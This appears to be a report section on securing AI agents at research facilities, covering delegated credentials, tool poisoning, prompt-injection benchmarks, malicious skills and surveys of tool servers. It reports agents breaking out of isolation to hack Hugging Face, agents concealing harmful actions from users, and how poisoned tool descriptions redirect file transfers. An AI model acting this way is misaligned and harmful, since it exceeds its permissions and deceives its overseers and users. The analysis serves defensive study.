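In PegasusAI Studio, a web environment where coding agents build and run scientific workflows, each agent acts under its user's identity (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). The user logs in with her university account through CILogon, a login service for research institutions. The platform then starts a separate container for her, creates a new token for the job scheduler, HTCondor, and puts the token in her home directory. Every program in the container, including every agent, runs under her user ID with her token.

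Studio has no shared service account, so an agent can't use the platform's own rights to reach another user's jobs. Similarly, a user with computing time on another cluster can lease nodes there and add them to Studio's pool, but only her jobs may run on them.

In one case study, an agent worked on a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87. Two runs had failed because three of the four software containers were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the containers and resubmitted the workflow, and all 55 jobs finished under the user's identity. This is evidence that Studio attributes jobs as intended, but it was a normal working session and didn't test whether the design withstands an attack.

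The scheduler token identifies the user and is not limited to one task, so an agent misled by hidden text could use it for any job she is allowed to submit. Studio relies on approval rules to reduce this risk. By default, the user must confirm every workflow submission. The agent must also ask before it edits her shell profile or its own configuration, because such an edit could change its permissions. In the public deployment, a filter removes access tokens from text before it reaches a model.

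The GlueX proposal by Panta and colleagues would narrow an agent's authority. Agents could search widely in read-only mode, within what the user may see, but would need a separate short-lived credential for each kind of change. Each credential would name both the person and the agent, work at only one service, and be limited by tool, action, target, time and state of approval. The model could choose an operation and fill in its values, but conventional code would check the permissions. Agents would never receive database passwords or general shell access.

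Many agent frameworks already support OpenID Connect, so Panta and colleagues see no need for special software. A short-lived token issued on behalf of a logged-in user could limit the environment her agent runs in. An agent normally could not approve a calibration or delete a required copy of the data. For such actions, a person would have to be present and log in with a stronger method. Jefferson Lab has not deployed these controls, so it is unknown how much they would slow or interrupt researchers' work.

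Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest an even shorter-lived delegation, which the interface would sign on demand and which would expire after one call. For run 42, the agent would receive one delegation to copy the dataset and another to start the job. A leaked delegation would be useless once the agent had used it. They report that commercial systems already work this way, but that research facilities would have to extend their identity systems to do the same.

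If software grants a delegation whenever the agent requests one, a misled agent can request another. Requiring a person to approve each delegation makes a workflow with hundreds of calls impractical. A workable compromise would be for the user to approve the task and its limits once, and for software to refuse any delegation outside those limits.

### Why identity across institutions is the "most-cited blocker"

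Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call identity and delegated authorization at the scale of whole facilities the "most-cited blocker" for agent interfaces in science. This is better read as the judgement of experienced practitioners than as a survey result, because the only source they cite for it is the paper by Pan and colleagues, and Kyle Chard and Ian Foster co-wrote both works.

An agent has to act for a scientist at several institutions without holding broad, long-lived credentials. In one study of bacterial motor proteins, for example, the agent needed access to two supercomputer centres. Each centre has its own accounts, allocations and rules, and a token from one works at the other only if that centre trusts the issuer.

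Services such as CILogon and Globus already let institutions recognise each other's users. For agents, the institutions would also have to agree on how to identify an agent, how to express a limit such as "this dataset, for this person, until noon", and how quickly permission withdrawn at one site ends at the others. Until they do, a researcher's easy solution is to keep a long-lived credential for every site on her own computer, where her agent can use all of them.

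The roadmap has two milestones for this problem. M11 is "zero-trust" coordination between agents, in which every system verifies each request, wherever it comes from, with a delay of less than a second. Without that speed, a workflow that needs a new permission for every call would spend much of its time waiting. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues rate M11 as open, meaning not yet achieved even in part. M18, which is new this year, is a common approach to agent identity and governance across institutions. Both are targeted for the second year of the two-year plan.

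### Who is accountable when the log shows only the user's name?

Thareja and colleagues designed PegasusAI Studio so that when an agent submits a job, the scheduler and the audit trail record it as the user's. The facility can then apply its existing quotas and rules, and it knows whom to contact if something goes wrong.

The scheduler's log correctly shows whose rights a job used, but not whether the user typed the command, an agent chose it, or a sentence in a downloaded file prompted it. If one version of an agent turns out to be faulty, the facility can't search the log for the other jobs that version submitted. To stop the agent quickly, the facility might have to suspend the user's account.

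Studio keeps other records that could help. It always stores usage figures for each user, such as the number of messages, the model and the duration of tool calls. It stores prompts and the arguments of tool calls, including shell commands, only if the user has agreed. If she has not, an investigator could see from these records that an agent was active when the damage occurred, but not which command it ran. Under the default setting, a submitted workflow also means that the user said yes at the confirmation step, though she may have overlooked a wrong path in the request.

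Panta and colleagues propose recording the person, the agent and the versions of the tools and policies in force for every consequential action. A separate list would identify the data, queries and reports that the agent received. They consider storing full prompts unnecessary and sometimes undesirable. With these records, an investigator could answer most questions without access to stored private conversations. Even without agents, a user's name can be an unreliable guide to who requested an action. GlueX's simulation system, for example, submits jobs through individual accounts, and only working conventions connect a job with the scientist who requested it.

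Better records would help a facility find the cause of a failure, but they wouldn't determine who is accountable for it. The cause may lie with the user, the operator who configured the harness, the publisher of the tool or the facility that issued a broad token. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe accountability as diffuse when agents act across institutions and list liability among the unresolved questions.

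In practice, a facility will probably hold the user responsible first, since it has her name. That is reasonable if she could limit what her agent was able to do. If the only token the facility offered covered all her files for six months, it shares the responsibility for what the agent did with that token.

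## Why does risk enter where the model can act?

A broad token does no damage until an agent uses it in a call. The case for concentrating on agent interfaces, and not only on the models behind them, rests on four claims:

1. Text in a conversation changes nothing outside the conversation.
2. A tool call can change something outside it, such as a file, a job queue or the position of a motor.
3. The call carries the user's rights, so the receiving service usually accepts it.
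4. The call may run before any person has read it.

If all four hold, a mistake that would only have produced a bad sentence in a chat affects what happens in the laboratory. The mistake may still come from the model, or from something the model read, but it takes effect at the interface.

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, a security analysis of open-source tool servers, add a reason from software design. Developers of a conventional program decide in advance which function calls which, but in an agent the model decides this during the run and can combine tools and arguments in ways no developer tested. An ordinary programming flaw in one tool can therefore have consequences well beyond a single request. Kumar and colleagues call tool servers a "natural choke point" for prevention and governance, which is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the same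 systems.

The claim about users' rights holds for most of the research systems described so far. The harness determines whether a person reads a call before it runs. Reading the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for approving calls beforehand. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final answer and the logs of its calls are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

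Skills weaken approval further. According to Li and colleagues, when a user approves a skill, it gains lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. In December 2025, security researchers exploited this permission to run live ransomware through a skill as a demonstration.

### Text can also do harm through its readers

The claim that text alone changes nothing is the weakest of the four, because people act on what they read. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested this with research agents and false data in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026). They altered real datasets on five social topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of autonomous vehicles, to support a conclusion chosen in advance. They placed the altered datasets on data-sharing sites, in private repositories that looked public to the agents, and gave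 the agents research questions that didn't mention any dataset.

The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of 450 runs. Their final write-up presented the false finding without a caveat in just under half of all runs, and they flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, with a false conclusion in 31% of its runs, compared with 55% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 62% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

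The datasets contained no hidden instructions, and the agents did nothing their users would have forbidden. For the false finding to do harm, a scientist would have to believe it and publish it or act on it. Text can therefore cause harm without a consequential tool call, but it does so more slowly, and somebody has a chance to check it first. When Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents examine each dataset's origin, look for statistical anomalies and compare it with related data, the rate of undetected false conclusions fell to zero. A prompt that merely described a rigorous scientist left it at about 17%. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether researchers would have noticed more.

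### Three routes to harm

**An agent can call a sound tool wrongly.** In a hypothetical example, an agent reads a motor position in micrometres from a notebook and passes the number to a tool that expects millimetres. The tool works as designed, and the value may be within the schema's allowed range, but the X-ray optic travels a thousand times too far and hits the sample holder. Besides the travel limits mentioned earlier, Du and colleagues want limits on speed and on combinations of instrument states.

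A model can reason well and still make a wrong call because it lacks information. At the Bionanoprobe, another APS instrument, software for choosing scan regions gives the model a compact record of the experiment instead of the whole conversation. The record includes the user's intent, the current settings and the last ten events. Du and colleagues warn that later decisions can't take account of anything the record omits. For example, if the record left out a user's early remark that one corner of the sample was fragile, the model could have sensible reasons for choosing that corner.

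**Hostile text can lead an agent to misuse a sound tool.** Agents in research read papers, datasets and code as part of their normal work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) says they differ from an ordinary chatbot because "the corpus is the input". It also argues that current defences cover retrieved papers, web pages and dataset documentation least well.

Some authors have already hidden instructions in their papers to get better reviews from AI reviewers. Keuper (2025) tested this method in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, using a thousand reviews that various models generated for conference papers. Very simple hidden instructions raised acceptance rates to as high as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so the instructions could raise those models' rates only slightly.

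The tools available to a model determine how much damage hidden text can do. A model that only writes reviews can at most mislead an editor. An agent with the same weakness and a file-transfer tool could send the user's unpublished data to a stranger, as in the confused-deputy example.

A tool can itself be malicious or defective. A connector might save results to a laboratory's file store, as promised, but also send a copy to the connector's author. The agent's call is correct and the reply looks normal, so neither the model nor the user has reason to suspect it. Li and colleagues report a campaign of malicious skills that reached more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 before defenders disrupted it. The skills collected cloud credentials, package-manager tokens and the SSH keys people use to log in to remote machines, including many research clusters.

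A tool can also do harm without any malicious intent, as the early PLAXIS server could with its assumed ground dimensions.

These routes need different checks. A reviewer who reads a connector's code has a reasonable chance of finding the part that sends a second copy. The same reviewer would find nothing wrong in the code of the motor tool or the transfer tool, because both do what their publishers promised.

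### How one tool can influence another

Tool poisoning takes effect before the model calls any tool, because the model first reads the descriptions from all connected servers. A hostile description of one tool can include a rule about how the agent should use other tools, and the model may treat this rule as part of the normal procedure.

The poisoned tool may never run. It needs no access to the user's files, because the agent's legitimate file tool already has it. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attack can therefore bypass a permission system that restricts new or untrusted tools.

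The attack can also change a single argument in a call that the user wanted. Suppose a researcher has connected a server that converts units, and one of its descriptions includes a false rule about where transferred files must go. She asks her agent to copy run 42 to the supercomputer. The agent calls the genuine transfer tool, but with a different destination. Of the three kinds of attack that Wang and colleagues tested, this one worked most often, with an average success rate of 46.7%. They suggest it is harder to detect because the call otherwise matches the user's request.

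*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies two further places where a hostile server can insert text. The first is the input schema, whose descriptions the model reads when it fills in the arguments. The second is the tool's result, which enters the context after the call and can influence whatever the agent does next.

Name collisions create a risk even when the model requests the right tool by name. If two servers both offer a tool called `read_file`, the harness has to reject one, rename one or let one definition replace the other. If an attacker's definition replaces the genuine one, calls meant for the genuine tool go to the attacker's server.

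These attacks are possible because all the servers share one context. According to national-security guidance cited by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, this arrangement blurs trust boundaries between components, and overlapping contexts can leak information from one task to another. So an institution that has approved two servers separately may still need to consider what happens when one agent uses both.

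### How often agents follow planted text

MCPTox was the first large benchmark for tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues took 45 real tool servers with 353 tools, added poisoned descriptions, and gave 20 model configurations ordinary requests. On average, the models wrote the harmful call in 36.5% of valid trials, and OpenAI's o1-mini did so in 72.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Most of these models are now old, and the benchmark recorded only the calls the models wrote, not what would have happened next.

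Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, repeated the exercise in July 2026 with 18 models and let the tool calls run. They used eleven agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building harnesses, and also OpenAI's interface without a framework. Each agent had a legitimate server with file and web tools, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. A separate server recorded whatever reached the attacker's address.

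The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 valid trials. The average depends on which models the researchers included, and the differences between models were very large:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An attack could count as successful in several ways. In 255 trials, about 3% of the total, the secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker's address. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which only recorded the call during the test. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, so 3% probably underestimates actual leaks.

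Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so newer models are not always more resistant. Recognising an attack does not guarantee that a model will resist it either, since in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

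The frameworks offered almost no protection. In nine of the twelve configurations, attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time, and a code review found that none of the twelve was designed to check tool descriptions for hostile text. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, which 14 of the 45 attack scenarios used. AG2 had the lowest, 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the outgoing calls. For five frameworks, the researchers' test code kept the hostile definition when names collided, so the test may overstate the danger of collisions in those frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli submitted five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. For now, a laboratory can't assume that its harness filters tool descriptions.

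Dziemian and colleagues measured how often skilled people can mislead an agent through a message, file or web page. In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents handled tasks such as sorting email, fixing code and moderating web content. An attack normally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

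The participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on agents' single-turn vulnerability, not as the frequency of attacks in the real world. But the rates include every failed draft, and an attacker can keep trying. Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. If a hostile text in a popular dataset reaches thousands of agents, some attacks would succeed even at a rate of 0.5%.

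The results depend heavily on how the researchers designed each test. DeepSeek-R1 followed the poisoned text in 70.9% of trials in MCPTox, but in only 3.6% of trials by Shaikh and Montaruli. The model versions and the attacks may differ, and a trial counts as resistant whenever the attack leaves no trace, so a model that handles tools badly can look safe. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero. These studies show that current agents sometimes follow planted text, and that the choice of model matters a great deal. They don't establish a failure rate for an agent at a beamline, because the tools, texts and user requests there are different.

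### Fifty calls at one per cent

Even without an attacker, small error rates add up over a long task. If each call has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* calls is:

```
P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With a 1% error rate and 50 calls, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The table gives the result for other values.

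| Error rate per call | 5 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The numbers help explain the earlier finding that most working agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. To keep the chance of any error in 50 calls below 5%, an agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per call.

However, errors are rarely independent. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested on supercomputers sometimes repeated a mistake within a session, and a hostile sentence that remains in the context can affect every later call. At the same average error rate, clustering makes an error-free run more likely, but a run with one error tends to have several. The formula also doesn't account for agents noticing and correcting some of their mistakes.

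The formula also counts every error equally, which is a more serious limitation. A better measure weights each call's error probability by the cost of the error:

```
expected loss = p1 × c1 + p2 × c2 + ... + pn × cn
```

Suppose a task consists of 49 database lookups and one deletion, each with a 1% chance of error. A wrong lookup wastes five minutes, and a wrong deletion destroys measurements that took 160 hours to collect. The expected loss is about 2.5 minutes for all the lookups and 96 minutes for the deletion, so the one irreversible call accounts for more than 97% of the total. Removing half the lookups would reduce the expected loss by little more than a minute, while a confirmation step that caught half of the wrong deletions would reduce it by 48 minutes.

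In research, calls other than deletions can also be irreversible. An X-ray exposure can damage a sample that nobody can replace, and a job can use up computing time that the project won't get back. A laboratory can't recall data that has left the institution, so a harmless read becomes irreversible once the agent sends the contents elsewhere. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which some detectors produce more data than a facility can store, so software filters the signals at the instrument. Nobody can re-examine what the filter discards, so if an agent configures it badly, the facility loses data even without a call to a deletion tool.

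Reversible errors can also do a lot of damage if nobody notices them. A wrong calibration file is easy to fix the same day, but not after ten groups have used it in their analyses. A facility deciding which calls need the most protection should therefore consider both whether it can undo the action and how soon somebody would discover the mistake.

### People make mistakes with the same tools

Scientists also move the wrong motor, overwrite files and submit jobs with bad settings. One objection is that it is unclear why agents need special treatment if a facility accepts this risk from sleep-deprived visitors.

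Du and colleagues largely accept the comparison. They describe an instrument agent as a "fallible operator" and want the physical limits to apply whoever sends the command. A facility without such limits is also at risk from its human users. They also recommend one lock for each instrument that covers agents, graphical control panels, notebooks and scripts. A guard inside the agent's harness can't detect that a scientist has started a scan from another program, so two individually correct commands could still conflict.

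Still, agents fail in some ways that people normally don't. A researcher would almost certainly ignore a line in a dataset's documentation asking her to send her files to an unknown address, but the weaker models in the poisoning tests followed comparable requests in nearly half of the trials. An agent can also issue many commands before an operator notices a problem, so Du and colleagues want a limit on the command rate and an immediate override. Laboratories that use the same model may also all be vulnerable to the same misleading text.

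Agents may still make fewer ordinary mistakes than people do. Neither the PLAXIS benchmark, with only twelve tunnels, nor the APS account can settle this. A facility could find out by keeping the same error records for agents and staff.

### Agents that need no registered tool

The other objection is that a catalogue of approved tools may give a false sense of control, because an agent with a command shell or open network access can do almost anything without a registered tool. It can write or download a program, or contact a service directly.

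An incident in July 2026 supports this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal cybersecurity tests several of its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organisation and a colleague from Redwood Research, describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

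The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their report, though independent, is narrow.

The circumstances were unusual. The models were running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity evaluations, and the main one was a highly capable research model that OpenAI had not released. An agent that aligns protein sequences has a different task and usually different abilities. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often research agents would try to break out.

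The attack shows that the list of three routes to harm is incomplete. The models pursued their tasks by means that their operators had tried to prevent, and OpenAI's account does not attribute the attack to a wrong coordinate, a hidden instruction or a malicious tool. Reviewing individual tools would not have caught this, because the agents found their own ways to act.

The incident still fits the claim that risk enters at the interface, as long as "interface" includes more than the tools in a registry. A shell, a network connection and a shared server all turn a model's output into operations on other systems. Some research agents already have this kind of access, including the nanoprobe agent and any agent that uses Purdue's cluster server. A list of approved tools covers only some of the actions these agents can take. The user account, the network and the machine that runs the code set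 the effective limits.

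## How secure are the tools and skills that anyone can install?

Besides limiting accounts and networks, a laboratory has to decide which software to allow. A researcher can install a tool server from a public code repository with a single command, or add a skill from a marketplace that accepts contributions from almost anyone. Several surveys have tried to measure how safe these packages are, but their main figures for tool servers range from about 5% to 92%, largely because the surveys count different problems.

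A package can be vulnerable, over-permissioned or malicious. A vulnerable package contains a mistake that an attacker can exploit. For example, a search tool might let the wording of a search change the database query behind it. An over-permissioned package works as its author intended but has more access than its task requires, like a literature tool whose key can also delete the user's library. A malicious package is designed to do harm. An author can fix a vulnerability, and a laboratory can restrict an over-permissioned package, but the laboratory has to remove a malicious package and replace every credential it could read. Most survey findings concern vulnerable or over-permissioned packages.

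### Why the figures for tool servers differ so much

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of open-source tool servers. Kumar and colleagues published a risk assessment of popular servers in March 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026), by the independent researcher Padilla, tested servers live over the internet. Two further surveys come from companies that sell security products: TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* and Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025).

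| Survey | Sample | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers, up to June 2025 | Automated scans | 7.2% with a general vulnerability; 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with over 100 GitHub stars, January 2026 | Automated code analysis | 86.0% with at least one weakness |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers listed in public directories, November 2025 to March 2026 | Automated audit with random manual checks | 23% with a problem besides missing authentication |
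| Padilla | 414 servers on the public internet, July 2026 | Live tests | 91.8% without OAuth; 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Skverer | 5,205 code repositories, 2025 | A language model read each README file | 53% use long-lived keys or tokens |

The 7.2% and 86.0% figures both come from automated analysis of source code. Hasan and colleagues used a general-purpose scanner, which most often reported exposed credentials, in 3.6% of servers. Kumar and colleagues combined up to three analysers, wrote 54 search queries of their own, and counted a server as weak if anything matched. They collected 15,962 matches but don't report what share were false alarms.

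More than half of those matches concern missing or faulty checks on who may call the server. This flaw is serious in a server that anyone can reach over the internet, but much less so in one that runs on a researcher's own computer and takes requests only from her harness. The code doesn't always show how people will use the server. TrendAI avoided this problem by leaving out 3,573 servers whose only fault was missing authentication. Including them would have made its figure 60%.

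Kumar and colleagues also rated how dangerous each weakness is:

```
risk of a weakness = (LA × LE × MI) × (TS × CC)
```

The first bracket represents likelihood. LA is the rated likelihood that this kind of attack succeeds, LE is the rated likelihood that attackers exploit this kind of weakness, and MI is the number of development stages at which the weakness can arise. The second bracket represents impact, where TS is typical severity and CC is the number of different consequences. All five values come from public catalogues of weaknesses and attacks, so they describe the type of flaw, not the particular server. The class that includes the confused deputy scores only 5, against 100 for the worst class. Kumar and colleagues warn that a low score can understate the danger, which depends on the resources the server can reach.

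They then combined these scores with the number of matches in each server and rescaled the results from 0 for the lowest server in the sample to 100 for the highest. Of the 191 servers with a weakness, 47.6% were rated high risk and 18.3% very high. These ratings are relative, so if the sample had included one far worse server, many of the others would have dropped into a lower band with no change to their code.

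Kumar and colleagues found that 87% of the servers with a weakness in a tool's code, such as one that lets a caller alter a database query, also had a weakness at the protocol level, mostly poor access control. They interpret this as a chain, in which poor access control lets an attacker reach the weak tool. The chain is plausible, but the 87% adds little evidence for it. Missing authorization alone affected 154 of the 191 servers, or 81%, so servers with weak tools were not much more likely than the rest to have a protocol-level weakness.

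Padilla's study is the best evidence that some of these flaws are real, because he manually verified every vulnerability he reported. In one server, which searches a collection of documents, a search could alter the database query, and the maintainer has since released a patch. Another server would fetch any web address it was given, including an internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. Its author fixed this by restricting the tool to approved sites.

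Padilla's percentages are less reliable than his individual findings. He excluded servers that answered his first request with an authentication error, so the sample favours servers without authentication. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or another token. In a scan of 464 servers, Padilla counted 106 (about 23%) that exposed tools without any credential, which is a better estimate of how many are open to anyone. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared. Many were probably short-lived experiments that no laboratory would rely on.

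### Popularity and badges are poor guides

TrendAI found that the average number of problems per server changed little with the number of stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) or recorded code changes. A researcher choosing between two servers will probably look at similar signs, such as how many people use them and how recently they were updated. Servers that a directory had marked as verified did about as badly as the others.

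One server with more than 100 stars passed text from tool calls directly to a function that runs it as Python code. TrendAI sells a product that inspects traffic between agents and tool servers, so it benefits from the conclusion that public signals can't be trusted. The result is still plausible because stars measure interest and many directories verify only who owns a server.

Surveys also disagree about how well authors maintain their servers. Hasan and colleagues found an average of 5.5 code changes a week, compared with 2.5 for traditional open-source software. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects in six marketplaces and classified more than half as abandoned or of low value. Both findings could be true, because a few very busy projects can raise the average. Abandoned servers are the greater worry for a laboratory, since nobody is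 likely to fix their flaws.

### Credentials and tools with too much power

According to Skverer, 88% of tool servers need credentials to reach another service. About 53% use API keys or personal access tokens, which tend to stay valid for a long time, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers with API keys, 79% take the key from an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. Other programs started from the same environment may also be able to read the key.

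Skverer's evidence is thin, because the language model read only the README files, not the code. He thinks the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials, and it couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. He also wanted to separate sensitive tools from harmless ones, but the READMEs didn't contain enough information. The survey therefore shows that many keys last a long time, but not how much each key allows, which matters because a long-lived key that can only read public data is a small risk. Astrix sells short-lived credentials for agents and released a free tool for storing keys along with the survey, so it has an interest in the problem seeming urgent.

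Tool authors can't always avoid long-lived keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many services behind tool servers don't support OAuth, so the author has to ask the user for an API key. A research group that connects an agent to an older database may have no better option unless the database changes its login system.

A tool itself can also be too powerful. Across 640 live servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and required no credential. He identified them by their names, descriptions and input schemas and sent only harmless test commands, so some may be less powerful than they appear. Many probably work as their developers intended, and the mistake was putting them on the public internet.

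### The dispute over starting a local server

In April 2026, the company OX Security reported that attackers could run arbitrary commands on a user's computer by exploiting how harnesses start local tool servers. A harness starts such a server by running a command, so anyone who controls that command can make the harness run a different program. The company also submitted a harmless test entry to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

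Anthropic replied that this behaviour is expected and that nothing runs without the user's permission. There is a good case for this view, because a harness must start a program to use a local server, and the protocol provides no way to tell whether that program is harmful. The same is true of any software that people download and run. Restricting start commands in the protocol itself would also block many legitimate servers.

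The argument for OX Security's position is that permission protects users only if they understand what they are permitting. A researcher who finds a server in a marketplace may assume that somebody has checked it, and few researchers can judge a start command by reading it. A protocol's defaults also spread to every product that adopts it. Padilla makes a similar argument about authentication, which MCP leaves optional. He compares MCP with the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which originally accepted network connections without a login, so a great many installations had to be fixed later.

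The two sides disagree more about who should prevent the harm than about the facts. Anthropic's position is reasonable for a protocol, but it leaves a gap if marketplaces don't check entries either. The marketplace test is good evidence of that gap, though it doesn't show how many people would have installed a harmful entry or agreed to run it. The basic design had not changed by August 2026, when Padilla described local servers as programs that the harness launches under the user's identity.

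A research facility should treat a local tool server like any other program that runs with a scientist's full access. If the facility already controls which programs people may install on an instrument computer, it should apply the same rule to the start commands in a harness's settings.

### Confirmed attacks through skills

The clearest evidence of deliberate harm comes from skills. According to Li and colleagues, a coordinated campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace. The skills delivered software that stole users' credentials. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count by Cisco, which sells security products, that found more than 800 malicious skills in the marketplace ClawHub, about 20% of the total.

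These are probably two counts of the same campaign. The 20% implies a marketplace of roughly 4,000 skills, but *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 18,412 on March 9, of which 800 would be only 4%. The percentage can change greatly within weeks as a marketplace grows, so the number of malicious skills is more informative than their share. The July campaign, with its 1.7 million installations, suggests that attackers are still interested.

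The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces for its *Technical Report* (2026). It confirmed 76 malicious payloads, including code that stole credentials or installed a hidden way into the computer. At least eight of the malicious skills were still available on the day the report came out. The report found critical security problems, which include flaws as well as attacks, in 13.4% of the skills.

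Snyk's blog post about the same study reported 1,467 malicious payloads in its headline, about 19 times as many as the report had confirmed. That number is 36.82% of the sample, the same share that Holzbauer and colleagues give for skills with lesser security flaws, such as an API key left in the text. The headline figure therefore seems to include skills that are vulnerable but not malicious. A facility that relied on it would conclude that more than a third of public skills are malicious, when the confirmed figure is closer to 2%.

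### How many other skills are unsafe?

The first large academic survey of skills, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), covered 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 26.1% of these skills had at least one vulnerability. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to be vulnerable as skills with only instructions. The survey put 5.2% of skills in its high-severity group.

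The survey excluded 7,353 skills because their repositories no longer existed. Marketplaces and users tend to remove malicious skills once they discover them, so the true rate of serious problems at the time may have been higher. The survey's December sample also predates the large campaigns of 2026. A follow-up study tested the behaviour of skills from a larger collection of 98,380 and confirmed two types of attacker, one that steals data and one that takes control of the agent.

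Holzbauer and colleagues make the best case that many warnings about skills are false alarms. They collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Depending on the scanner and the marketplace, between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed a security scan. A scanner usually checks the skill alone, so it may flag a skill that reads passwords even if it belongs to a well-documented password manager. The researchers took 2,887 cases that two of their own scans had flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with the project around it. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

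That is 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills. The figure is uncertain because the language model read only excerpts of each project, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two people checked a random sample of 20 flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 still online to be harmless, but a sample of 18 could easily miss a problem that affects one project in fifty.

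The main limitation is that this part of the study left out ClawHub, where the February campaign took place, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare them with. The low figure may be fair for skills that belong to an established project, but it is weak evidence about the marketplace with the best-documented attacks.

Holzbauer and colleagues also found a risk that inspecting a skill's text would not reveal. Two of the marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If an author renames or abandons an account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and put different files behind the same link. This was possible for seven repositories with 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 recorded downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and told the marketplaces.

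### Do these figures apply to research tools?

None of the main surveys gives separate results for scientific tools, though their samples may include servers for scientific databases. Kumar and colleagues describe their servers by popularity and type of weakness, and TrendAI's examples come from cryptocurrency trading, office software and business databases. The published case closest to a research tool is the document-search server in Padilla's study.

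A laboratory's own tools differ from the surveyed ones in ways that affect each kind of problem. A server that a beamline scientist wrote for her own instrument is unlikely to be malicious. The known campaigns put their skills in public marketplaces, where many people would install them, and a tool with ten users in one building offers an attacker much less. But an attack could still reach her server through any public software packages it depends on.

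Ordinary mistakes are probably at least as common in laboratory tools. The author is often an expert in the instrument rather than in software security, and there may be no outside users to report a flaw. TrendAI's comparison weakly supports this, because the least popular servers had about as many problems on average as the most popular ones. But all of those servers were public, and a facility with professional software staff may do considerably better.

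Excessive power is the problem that applies most directly to research tools, because many of them are powerful on purpose. TrendAI's survey would probably count the nanoprobe's `execute_python_code` tool as a problem, since it lists tools that run a user's code as "vulnerable by design". Purdue's cluster server resembles the shell tools that worried Padilla, although it works on systems that already require a login. Scientists need these tools to run code, but the surveys mostly did not examine the accounts and machines that limit what the tools can do.

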